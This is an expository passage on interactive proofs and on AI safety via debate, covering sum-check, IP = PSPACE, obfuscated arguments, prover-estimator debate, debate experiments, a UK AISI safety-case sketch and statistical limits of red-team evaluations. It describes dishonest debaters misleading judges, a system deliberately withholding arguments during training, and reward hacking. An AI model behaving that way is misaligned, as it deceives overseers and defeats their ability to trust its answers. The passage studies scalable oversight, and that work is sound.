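Most interactive proofs for harder claims rely on a protocol for checking a very long sum. Let g be a polynomial in m variables in which no variable has an exponent above d. The prover claims to know the sum of g over all 2^m ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p matters. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, describes a protocol with one round for each variable:

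1. The prover sends a polynomial in the current variable alone. An honest prover obtains it by fixing the earlier variables at the verifier's previous challenges and summing g over all 0/1 settings of the later ones.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial has degree at most d and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the currently claimed value.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and p − 1. The polynomial's value there becomes the next claimed value.

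After the last round, the verifier computes g at the m challenges and compares the result with the last claimed value.

In this example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ and p = 7. The values of g at the four pairs of bits are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. The table shows an honest prover who claims 3 and a dishonest one who claims 4, both given the same challenges.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
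|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First message | 3x₁ | 4x₁ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Value at challenge 4 | 12, or 5 modulo 7 | 16, or 2 modulo 7 |
| Second message | 4x₂ + 4 | 2x₂ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 8 = 12, or 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Value at challenge 2 | 12, or 5 | 4 |
| Verifier's own g(4, 2) | 12, or 5 | 12, or 5 |
| Result | accept | reject |

The dishonest prover cannot send the true polynomial 3x₁, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Any other line agrees with 3x₁ at most at one point. The line 4x₁ agrees with it only at 0. If the first challenge is 0, the prover escapes and can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise the prover has another false claim to defend. The second message, 2x₂, agrees with the true polynomial, 4x₂ + 4, only at 5. The chance of escaping in one of the two rounds is 1/7 + (6/7)(1/7) = 13/49, or about 27%.

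In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim goes undetected with probability at most md/p. A larger prime makes this probability negligible. With 100 variables, degree 10 and a prime near 10¹⁸, the bound is about one in 10¹⁵.

In the midpoint game, a Black who chose halves at random would almost never find a lone illegal step. Polynomials make random challenges effective because a false message has the wrong value at nearly every challenge. Barrington and Maciel (2000) note in *Proofs, Games, and Alternation* how surprising it is that a questioner who only tosses coins can replace a clever opponent.

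A dishonest prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 0 could have passed the test above. A transcript is therefore not a witness, because it convinces only people who trust that the verifier chose each challenge at random after receiving the prover's message.

### From formulas to polynomials

To apply sum-check to logic, one replaces a formula with a polynomial that has the same values on bits. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The clauses of the earlier example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), turn into

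[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] · [1 − b(1 − c)] · [1 − a(1 − b)c].

This equals 1 for the three assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the other five, so its sum over all eight assignments is 3. At a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, its value is −170. That number has no logical meaning, but the verifier can easily compute it, and the last step of sum-check requires this kind of calculation.

The protocol can therefore confirm how many assignments satisfy a formula with n variables, provided that p is larger than 2ⁿ, so that different counts have different remainders. A formula is unsatisfiable if this count is 0, so every coNP claim has an interactive proof.

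The hospital manager's critic can use this too. The critic names ten nurses, and both sides use Cook's method to turn "this rota works without them" into a formula. The critic then proves by sum-check that no assignment satisfies the formula. Establishing the flaw takes both the ten names and the sum-check conversation.

Lund and colleagues first found such a protocol for a different counting problem, the *permanent* of a matrix. Suppose a table has a row for each of N nurses and a column for each of N shifts, with a 1 where the nurse is qualified for the shift and a 0 elsewhere. Its permanent is the number of ways to give each nurse a different shift they are qualified for. Hall's theorem makes it easy to decide whether such a rota exists, but counting the rotas is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

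Their protocol first splits the count according to which shift the first nurse takes. The prover states the number of ways to complete each case, and the verifier checks that they add up to the claimed total. To avoid following every case, the verifier repeatedly merges two claims into one. If the claims concern tables C and D, the prover sends the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x, and the verifier picks a random x. If either claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false. With a prime p larger than N!, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below N³/p. For 20 nurses, this is less than one in 10¹⁴.

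Seinosuke Toda had recently shown that a counting oracle is enough to decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The whole hierarchy therefore has interactive proofs, although theorists had generally believed that even coNP-complete problems did not.

### Quantifiers and degree

A claim with many alternations needs more than a sum. Wu's *The sum-check protocol* replaces each quantifier with an operation on polynomials. "For every x, P" becomes P(0) · P(1), where 0 and 1 are the values of x, and "there is an x such that P" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). The whole quantified formula then evaluates to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The verifier can remove these operations one at a time, as in sum-check, but for each "for every" it tests the product instead of the sum.

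Each operation multiplies two polynomials, which can double the exponents of the remaining variables. After 100 quantifiers an exponent could reach 2¹⁰⁰, and the prover's first message would then be too long to write down.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, overcame this problem by adding dummy variables to the formula. Alexander Shen then found a simpler method, which Wu's notes use. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, one can replace P at any stage with

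(1 − x) · P(0) + x · P(1),

which has the same values on bits but contains x only to the first power. Doing this for every remaining variable after each quantifier keeps the exponents small.

Each replacement takes its own round. Suppose the verifier has fixed x at 4, and the claimed value is v. The prover sends P as a polynomial Q in x, and the verifier checks that (1 − 4) · Q(0) + 4 · Q(1) equals v. The verifier then picks a new random value for x, and the next claim concerns P at that value.

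For 100 variables, this adds 5,050 rounds to the 100 for the quantifiers. If the formula has 400 clauses, each polynomial has degree at most 400 in the 100 rounds closest to the formula and at most 2 in all the others. The verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most 50,000/p, which is less than one in ten trillion for a prime p near 10¹⁸.

Deciding quantified formulas is complete for PSPACE, so every PSPACE claim has an interactive proof. Conversely, every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, so IP = PSPACE. An ordinary procedure can go through the tree of all possible conversations using only polynomial memory, taking the best reply at each of the prover's turns and averaging over the coin flips at each of the verifier's. This gives the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept.

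According to Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, the result for the hierarchy dates from 13 December 1989, and Shamir's followed on 26 December.

Since PSPACE is closed under complement, a prover can establish either that a claim is true or that it is flawed. If a player says that a Hex move wins and a critic says that it loses, whoever is right has an interactive proof, even if neither side has a short witness.

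### Why the conversation has to be long

The proof that two networks differ takes only two messages, because the verifier can send all twenty shuffled copies at once. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every coNP claim had an interactive proof with similarly few messages, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The argument begins by converting any proof with a fixed number of rounds into a standard form, called *Arthur–Merlin*, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies once.

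1. Take a Σ₂ problem, where the answer is yes exactly when there is a y such that R(x, y, z) holds for every z. The prover can send y. What remains is a coNP claim, which by assumption has a proof in the standard form.
2. Suppose y has at most l bits, so there are fewer than 2^(l+1) possibilities. By repeating the proof, the verifier reduces the chance of accepting any particular wrong y to 2^−(l+3).
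3. The verifier can now send the random bits first and let the prover choose y afterwards. Even then, the chance that some wrong y gets through is below 1/4. The proof again consists of random bits and one reply.
4. One can adjust such a proof so that a true statement always has a convincing reply. The answer is then yes exactly when, for every string of random bits, there is a reply that the verifier accepts. This is a Π₂ statement, so Σ₂ lies in Π₂ and the hierarchy collapses.

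The result also gives a reason to think that deciding whether two networks match is not NP-complete. Galanaki (2012) explains in *Short Interactive Proofs* that if this problem were NP-complete, every coNP claim would have a two-message proof like the one with shuffled copies.

The swap in step 3 lengthens the random string, so it is impractical for shortening long conversations. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapses the Exponential Hierarchy*, calculate that reducing m messages of l bits to two takes about l^(m−1) random bits. With 1,000-bit messages, that is a million bits for three messages but 10²⁹⁷ for a hundred.

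They also prove that if coNP had interactive proofs with even a number of rounds bounded by a power of log n, a larger hierarchy that allows exponentially long strings would collapse, which is unlikely. The best protocol they knew of for coNP-complete problems uses a number of rounds proportional to n.

Interaction does not help much with claims that already have witnesses, either. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) found evidence that a prover for an NP-complete problem cannot send far fewer bits than an ordinary witness contains.

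### What the honest prover must compute

The verifier in these protocols does little computation, but the honest prover usually has to do a lot. In the first round of sum-check with 100 variables, the prover must add up 2⁹⁹ values of the polynomial for each of d + 1 points. At a billion values per second, a single point would take about 20 trillion years.

For PSPACE-complete problems, no protocol can reduce the honest prover's work to polynomial time unless PSPACE equals BPP. If both sides ran in polynomial time, anyone could simulate the whole conversation and find the answer without a prover.

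A prover that knows the answer may still be unable to prove it. Suppose a satisfiability solver shows that a formula has no solution by ruling out huge numbers of assignments at once. The first polynomial in sum-check is then 0 at 0 and 1, but it can have other values elsewhere, and the prover cannot get those from the solver's work. Lund and colleagues asked whether unsatisfiability has an interactive proof in which the honest prover only has to answer questions about satisfiability. In their protocol, the prover must count solutions, which appears to be much harder.

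Proving a claim about a permanent is no harder than computing permanents, because the prover can answer every question the verifier asks by computing permanents. The verifier can therefore check an untrusted program for permanents by using it as the prover. With high confidence, the verifier either confirms the program's answer for a given matrix or establishes that the program makes a mistake on some matrix. If permanents had circuits of polynomial size, a prover could send such a circuit, and the verifier could use it to compute the prover's answers without further interaction.

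### Doubly efficient proofs

In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) looked for protocols whose prover and verifier could both run on real computers. In a *doubly efficient* proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, so checking takes little longer than reading the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

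Earlier protocols required too much work from the honest prover, even when the original computation was easy. If a computation uses only about log n bits of memory on an n-bit input, translating it with the midpoint game gives a quantified formula with at least about (log n)² variables, and the prover must sum over all their settings. For an input of a million bits, that is about 2⁴⁰⁰ settings.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the translation by working directly with a circuit for the computation. They divide its gates into layers and represent the values in each layer by a polynomial. Sum-check reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the next layer's polynomial at one random point. Repeating this for each layer leads to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check by computing the value itself. The number of rounds therefore depends mainly on the circuit's *depth*, the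 number of layers.

*Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2021) gives a method that needs only a constant number of rounds and requires the delegated computation to use little memory instead of having low depth.

| Claims covered | Honest prover | Verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of PSPACE | exponential time | polynomial time | polynomial |
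| circuits of size S and depth d | polynomial in S | n times a polynomial in d and log S | about d · log S |
| polynomial time, with memory below √n | polynomial time | nearly linear time | constant |

The memory in the last row does not include the input. The verifier's time in that row is roughly n + s² · n^δ for memory s, where δ can be any positive constant. A smaller δ requires more rounds, but the number of rounds does not grow with n.

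Some universal claims fall within these limits. Suppose a prover claims that no five people in a network of 1,000 are all friends with each other. This claim covers about 8 × 10¹² groups of five. Goldreich describes a simple sum-check proof in which the prover's work is polynomial for any fixed group size, and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the size of the network.

But doubly efficient proofs exist only for problems in BPP, which the verifier could solve alone in polynomial time. They save the verifier work on computations that are already feasible, but they do not make general PSPACE claims feasible to prove. Goldreich adds that the problems must be solvable with nearly linear memory, and that it is unknown whether every problem that meets both conditions has such a proof.

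A verifier who accepts weaker soundness can handle more problems. An *argument* is a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Under cryptographic assumptions, every problem in BPP has a doubly efficient argument. Some unproved assumption is unavoidable, because Goldreich shows that if an argument is not also sound against unlimited provers, then PSPACE does not have polynomial-size circuits, which nobody has proved.

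### The verifier needs a formal statement

The prover and verifier must start from the same exact statement of the claim. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues requires a circuit with a short description from which the verifier can work out how the gates connect. For an arbitrary circuit, the verifier must first read the whole circuit, which takes as long as running it. The verifier can do this before seeing the input and keep only a short summary, but each summary is safe to use for only one proof.

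A more basic limit arises when nobody can write the test down and a human judge serves as an oracle instead. The theorem that some flaws lack witnesses still applies, but the proof that IP equals PSPACE does not carry over. That proof needs the value of a polynomial at points such as a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, which don't correspond to actual replies, and a judge can only give verdicts on actual replies.

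Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Fortnow later reported that Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle in 2026 for which even some problems that quantum computers solve in polynomial time have no interactive proof. So a company that wants to prove that every possible reply to a request would fail a human judge's test cannot rely on these protocols unless it can express the test as a formula or program.

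## Debate between two AI systems before a limited judge

An interactive proof is no help if the test for a good rota is a head nurse's unwritten judgment. But a critic who has named ten absent nurses can simply invite an opponent to produce a rota that the head nurse will accept. If a skilled opponent who wants the critic to lose cannot find one, there probably is none. The opponent's failure serves as evidence in place of the missing witness, and the head nurse only has to judge actual rotas.

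In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through contests of this kind. A person may be unable to see what is wrong with an AI system's answer. A second system can point out flaws, but "flaws could have their own flaws", which someone must point out in turn. In their example, a traveller asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would not know about the express service.

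In the full game, both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing against each other, as Go programs do. Once the systems are trained, a user can take an answer without holding a debate.

### Two players for two quantifiers

Irving and colleagues analyzed what such a game could achieve in theory by replacing the person with a polynomial-time procedure H. Alice's statements set the ∃ variables of a formula, Bob's set the ∀ variables, and H tests the result. If only Alice speaks, H can judge NP claims. If Bob may reply once, H can judge Σ₂ claims, and with n statements it can judge Σₙ claims. With polynomially many statements, the game can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses the earlier game for quantified formulas,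 with Alice as White and Bob as Black. It still works if H consults an oracle, such as a human judge, because H only has to assess statements the players actually make.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that, the judge only adds and subtracts.

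The theorem assumes optimal play. In this example, Bob has to know the true counts, and computing them would take about 2⁵⁰ steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. If Bob guesses, he will almost always miss a single hidden error, as in the midpoint game. When Bob finds no error, the judge cannot tell whether there is none or Bob is not good enough to find it. A judge who believes only what the transcript proves is therefore limited to claims in NP. Irving and colleagues hope that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat this as a question for experiments.

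In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that debate also assumes one of the two systems argues for the truth. Their alternative uses a single prover, which the verifier can reset to an earlier state so that its later answers cannot depend on the questions erased by the reset. The method applies to computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change.

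### Other ways of training with a limited judge

Evan Hubinger extended this analysis to other proposals for supervising AI systems. The table gives the updated list from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Proposal | How it works | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | the model copies a person's answers | P |
| Debate | two models argue before a person | PSPACE |
| Amplification | the model learns from a person who can consult the model | EXPTIME |
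| Recursive reward modelling | a person with AI help scores the model | EXPTIME |
| Market making | one model predicts a person's conclusion, and another tries to change the prediction with arguments | EXPTIME |
| Debate with cross-examination | debaters can also question separate copies of each other | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | messages can refer to texts of any length | all decidable problems |

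The EXPTIME proofs resemble the earlier game about single tape squares, except that the person asks the model about the squares at the previous step. This chain of questions can go back exponentially many steps, but a debate has only polynomially many turns.

Hubinger assumes that the person can carry out any polynomial-time procedure and that training produces a perfect model. The classes are only lower bounds. A higher class does not make a proposal safer, because in a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ answers, each relying on earlier ones, an early mistake can make all the later answers wrong.

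### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They fixed several problems with the rules but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the error. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

A simple version concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range where a smaller factor would lie into two halves, and says that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater can run a fast primality test and so knows that one of these statements is false, but does not know which. A debater who always knew which one was false could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

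The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can answer in the same way, by claiming that some step of the proof is wrong without knowing which one. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and if the judge checks a few random steps of the dishonest one, those will almost certainly be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The dishonest debater constructs one by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then treats the subclaim as true and repeats the procedure. Eventually the argument rests on many plausible claims,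 some of them false, and the wrong answer is easy to derive. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had around 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. Debate could reach PSPACE because the debaters had unlimited computing power.

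### Doubly efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The dispute concerns a computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. In the simplest protocol:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
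2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can find any error by repeating the computation, so each honest side needs about T log T steps. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is. This protocol lets the judge read only selected parts of the record. If the judge must read everything, the debaters can play the midpoint game instead, and the judge's time grows with the memory the computation uses.

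People sometimes disagree about the same question, so a second protocol has Alice state the probability that a human rater would say yes. Each side then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides whether the answer counts as yes, so neither side can rig it. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she puts the probability that a rater would find a serious flaw in one of them at ¾. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a serious flaw is close enough to ¾.

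Alice could still shift every probability by too little for the judge to notice, and over T steps these shifts might reverse the result. The protocol therefore requires a *Lipschitz* condition, which says that changing the raters' probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K². In the worst case K is about as large as T, and the debate then needs far more judgements than the original computation. Even for K = 1, the published constants require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. (The researchers also verified a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.)

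The protocols also work for NP claims if the honest side already has the witness. In either case, someone must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. This requirement avoids obfuscated arguments, but it also means the protocols cannot examine arguments too long to write down. They therefore cannot, in general, settle the hospital manager's claim about ten absences, because the obvious argument for it needs a rota for every set of absences. If the manager has a short proof, such as the one from Hall's theorem, the debate can save the judge from reading all of it.

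### Betting on the error's location

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate protocol meant to keep long arguments without requiring anyone to find a hidden error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice says whether her main claim is true or false, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
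2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then gives q subclaims that together determine whether the claim is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice gains points if these probabilities conflict with Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. The bigger the conflict, the more points are at stake.
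5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice also gets a small initial reward if her answer agrees with a random draw based on Bob's first estimate. The points available grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when the human judge finally exposes Bob's errors.

Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims that must all be true for her main claim to hold, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. Alice gains very little because she cannot find the error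 either.

The theorem gives Bob a strategy of this sort against any Alice whose behaviour is fixed in advance, and it keeps her average gain from his mistakes below any chosen amount η. His work is at most proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims, n is the length of the input, and d is the number of levels in the argument. Each step of that work may consult Alice's model. The number of subclaims must be small, because 2^(3q) is already about a billion when q is 10.

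An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that a majority did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead depends on all q subclaims, a mistake in any one overturns it, so ρ equals q.

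Stability determines whether the protocol saves any work. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1). If the players repeatedly halve a record of T steps, all of which must be correct, then ρ is 2, d is log₂ T, and the guaranteed payoff is 1/(2T). Bob must keep η below this, so the bound on his work grows at least as fast as T², and writing out all T steps would take less work. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions supported by many independent pieces of evidence than to ordinary mathematical proofs.

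Bob can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but he can also defeat a true argument that is unstable, in which case the protocol fails to confirm a correct answer. The protocol also covers only claims for which either answer, yes or no, would have evidence that people could check step by step, much like NP∩coNP. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

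### How much the judge must read

A debate can be very long even if the judge's final test is simple. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of the transcript and the input the judge has to read. Its method again gives most of the work to the debaters. Suppose a circuit with m gates would normally decide the winner from the whole transcript. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address and the values of the gate and its two inputs, which take at most log₂ m + 3 bits.

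Every PSPACE problem has a debate that a polynomial-size circuit can judge, so the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits. Conversely, every problem that a debate can decide with a judge who reads O(log n) bits is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint for each input length. If the answer can depend on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

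For an input of a million bits, the paper suggests the judge needs around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. Twenty is the lower bound, and the method needs more if the judging circuit is large. With 10¹² gates, the bound is 43, still a small number. But the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the small number of queries does not answer the objection about obfuscated arguments. The judge can also determine the winner from 43 bits only if the judge's standard can be written as a circuit.

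### Experiments with people and models

Many experiments have given debaters information that the judge lacks. In the 2018 paper, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments often used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and hid the text from the judge. A relevant quotation can then act as a witness, so a debate may help without a long chain of objections and replies.

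Debate is often compared with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier evidence that stronger consultants make judges less accurate, because judges agree with them more often. Beating consultancy therefore does not show that debate is better than letting the judge answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments without hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers to questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. In each of three rounds, both wrote a statement of up to 100 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Across five experiments, 507 human judges chose between two answers before and after the exchange. About half of them started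 with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows the share of correct answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the exchange had no effect.

| Judge and method | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
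| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate helped the human judges, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The group that read debates also started less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no support for this. The models already knew most of the answers. Debate made one of them more accurate and possibly the other less accurate.

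These debates included replies to replies, but answering the questions did not require them in the way that checking a ∀∃ claim does. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft in the 1970s or only supported exploratory research, which a reliable history book could settle.

Other experiments use debate to score a model's answers for training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge saw the problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's view of it. According to Carro and colleagues, debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate led to less *reward hacking* than standard training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when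 a model earns a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. The paper's sample debates have three turns, in which one model gives a solution, a second criticises it and the first replies, while debates in the theorem have polynomially many.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that people tended to judge more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although few judges gave each kind of reason. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, in which obfuscated arguments appeared, tested recursive argument more directly than these experiments did.

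### From a theorem to an approval

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched how a developer might use debate in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system in the sketch does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The developer must defend four claims:

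- training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game;
- a system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε of cases;
- the error rate stays below ε after deployment;
- errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim is difficult because a system may deliberately avoid trying arguments that would earn a high reward. For example, it might always withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Training could then appear finished even though a much better strategy existed. UK AISI knows of no reliable way to rule this out.

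The second claim depends on both the protocol and the judges. The sketch uses prover–estimator debate, which needs stable arguments, but leaves the space for evidence of stability blank. Judges must also be free of large systematic errors, because training would teach the debaters to exploit those errors. Even an exhaustive debate could go wrong if Alice used a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another elsewhere. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but the prover–estimator protocol does not include it.

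For the third claim, the developer would keep training the system during deployment on debates about its answers and actions. This works only if the system can do little damage before the next update corrects it. The fourth claim therefore requires that a disaster take more bad actions than the system could commit before that update. UK AISI assumes that each error is as harmful as possible and concludes that current techniques cannot support a strong case. Where a single bad action could cause a disaster, even a proven low error rate would not be enough to justify approval.

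## Sampling in place of a universal claim

The claim that a program rarely fails is weaker than the claim that it works for every input, but it is much easier to test. Suppose the hospital manager again submits a program π that produces a rota for any ten absences. The universal claim is that π's rota works for every set of absences x. The statistical claim is that π fails with probability at most ε when x is drawn at random from a distribution D, which assigns a probability to each set. The choice of D matters. If only ten nurses are qualified for intensive care, a uniform draw has one chance in 2.2 × 10¹⁶ of selecting all ten as absent, but an infection on their ward might make them all absent at once.

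### How many clean trials are enough

A tester draws n sets of absences independently from D and checks π's rota for each. If π's failure rate is above ε, the chance that all n trials are clean is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to choose

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, ln 20 is about 3, so the tester needs about 3,000 trials. If none fails, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A program with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a program that passed meets this bound also depends on how many bad programs people submit, so it need not be 95%. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

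The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. But 0.1% of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ sets is 22 trillion sets on which π may still fail. With uniform draws, pushing the bound below a single set would take three times as many trials as there are sets. (The random challenges in sum-check do not have this weakness.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to public collections of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 1,000 would give no harmful answers to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. The first three rows of the table use the sizes of StrongREJECT, of a 520-prompt test, and of the largest collection in that review.

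| Clean trials | Bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate | Chance that the test reveals a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 9.5 million | 0.03% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million | 0.05% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 95% |

A test of 3,000 trials would therefore almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, even though that failure would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

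The bounds also rest on several premises, among which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists independent trials, an accurate judge and an unchanged system. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the 3,000 trials are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more information than 30 trials. Repeated testing can also mislead. If a program fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time and its developer runs the test up to twenty times, making useless repairs in between, the chance of at least one clean result is almost 64%.

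*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. After every trial, the tester updates an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a failure nobody has seen before. With high probability, all of these bounds are correct, so the tester can stop as soon as one falls below a chosen threshold.

Published results do not always allow such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer does not state the number of trials or the rounding rule. A reported 0.0% could be any rate below 0.05%, which allows up to 500,000 failures in a billion uses. The definition of a trial also varies. In the same comparison, the trials in an OpenAI result are repeated attempts at one task,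 while those in an Anthropic result are separate tasks, each with 30 attempts.

An advantage of sampling over a list of flaws is that it weights each flaw by how often it causes trouble. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

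### Sampling when the response is unknown

The manager originally claimed that *some* rota exists for every set of ten absences, without naming a program. A tester can still draw 3,000 sets of absences, but must then determine whether each has a working rota. This problem is NP-complete when shifts can clash.

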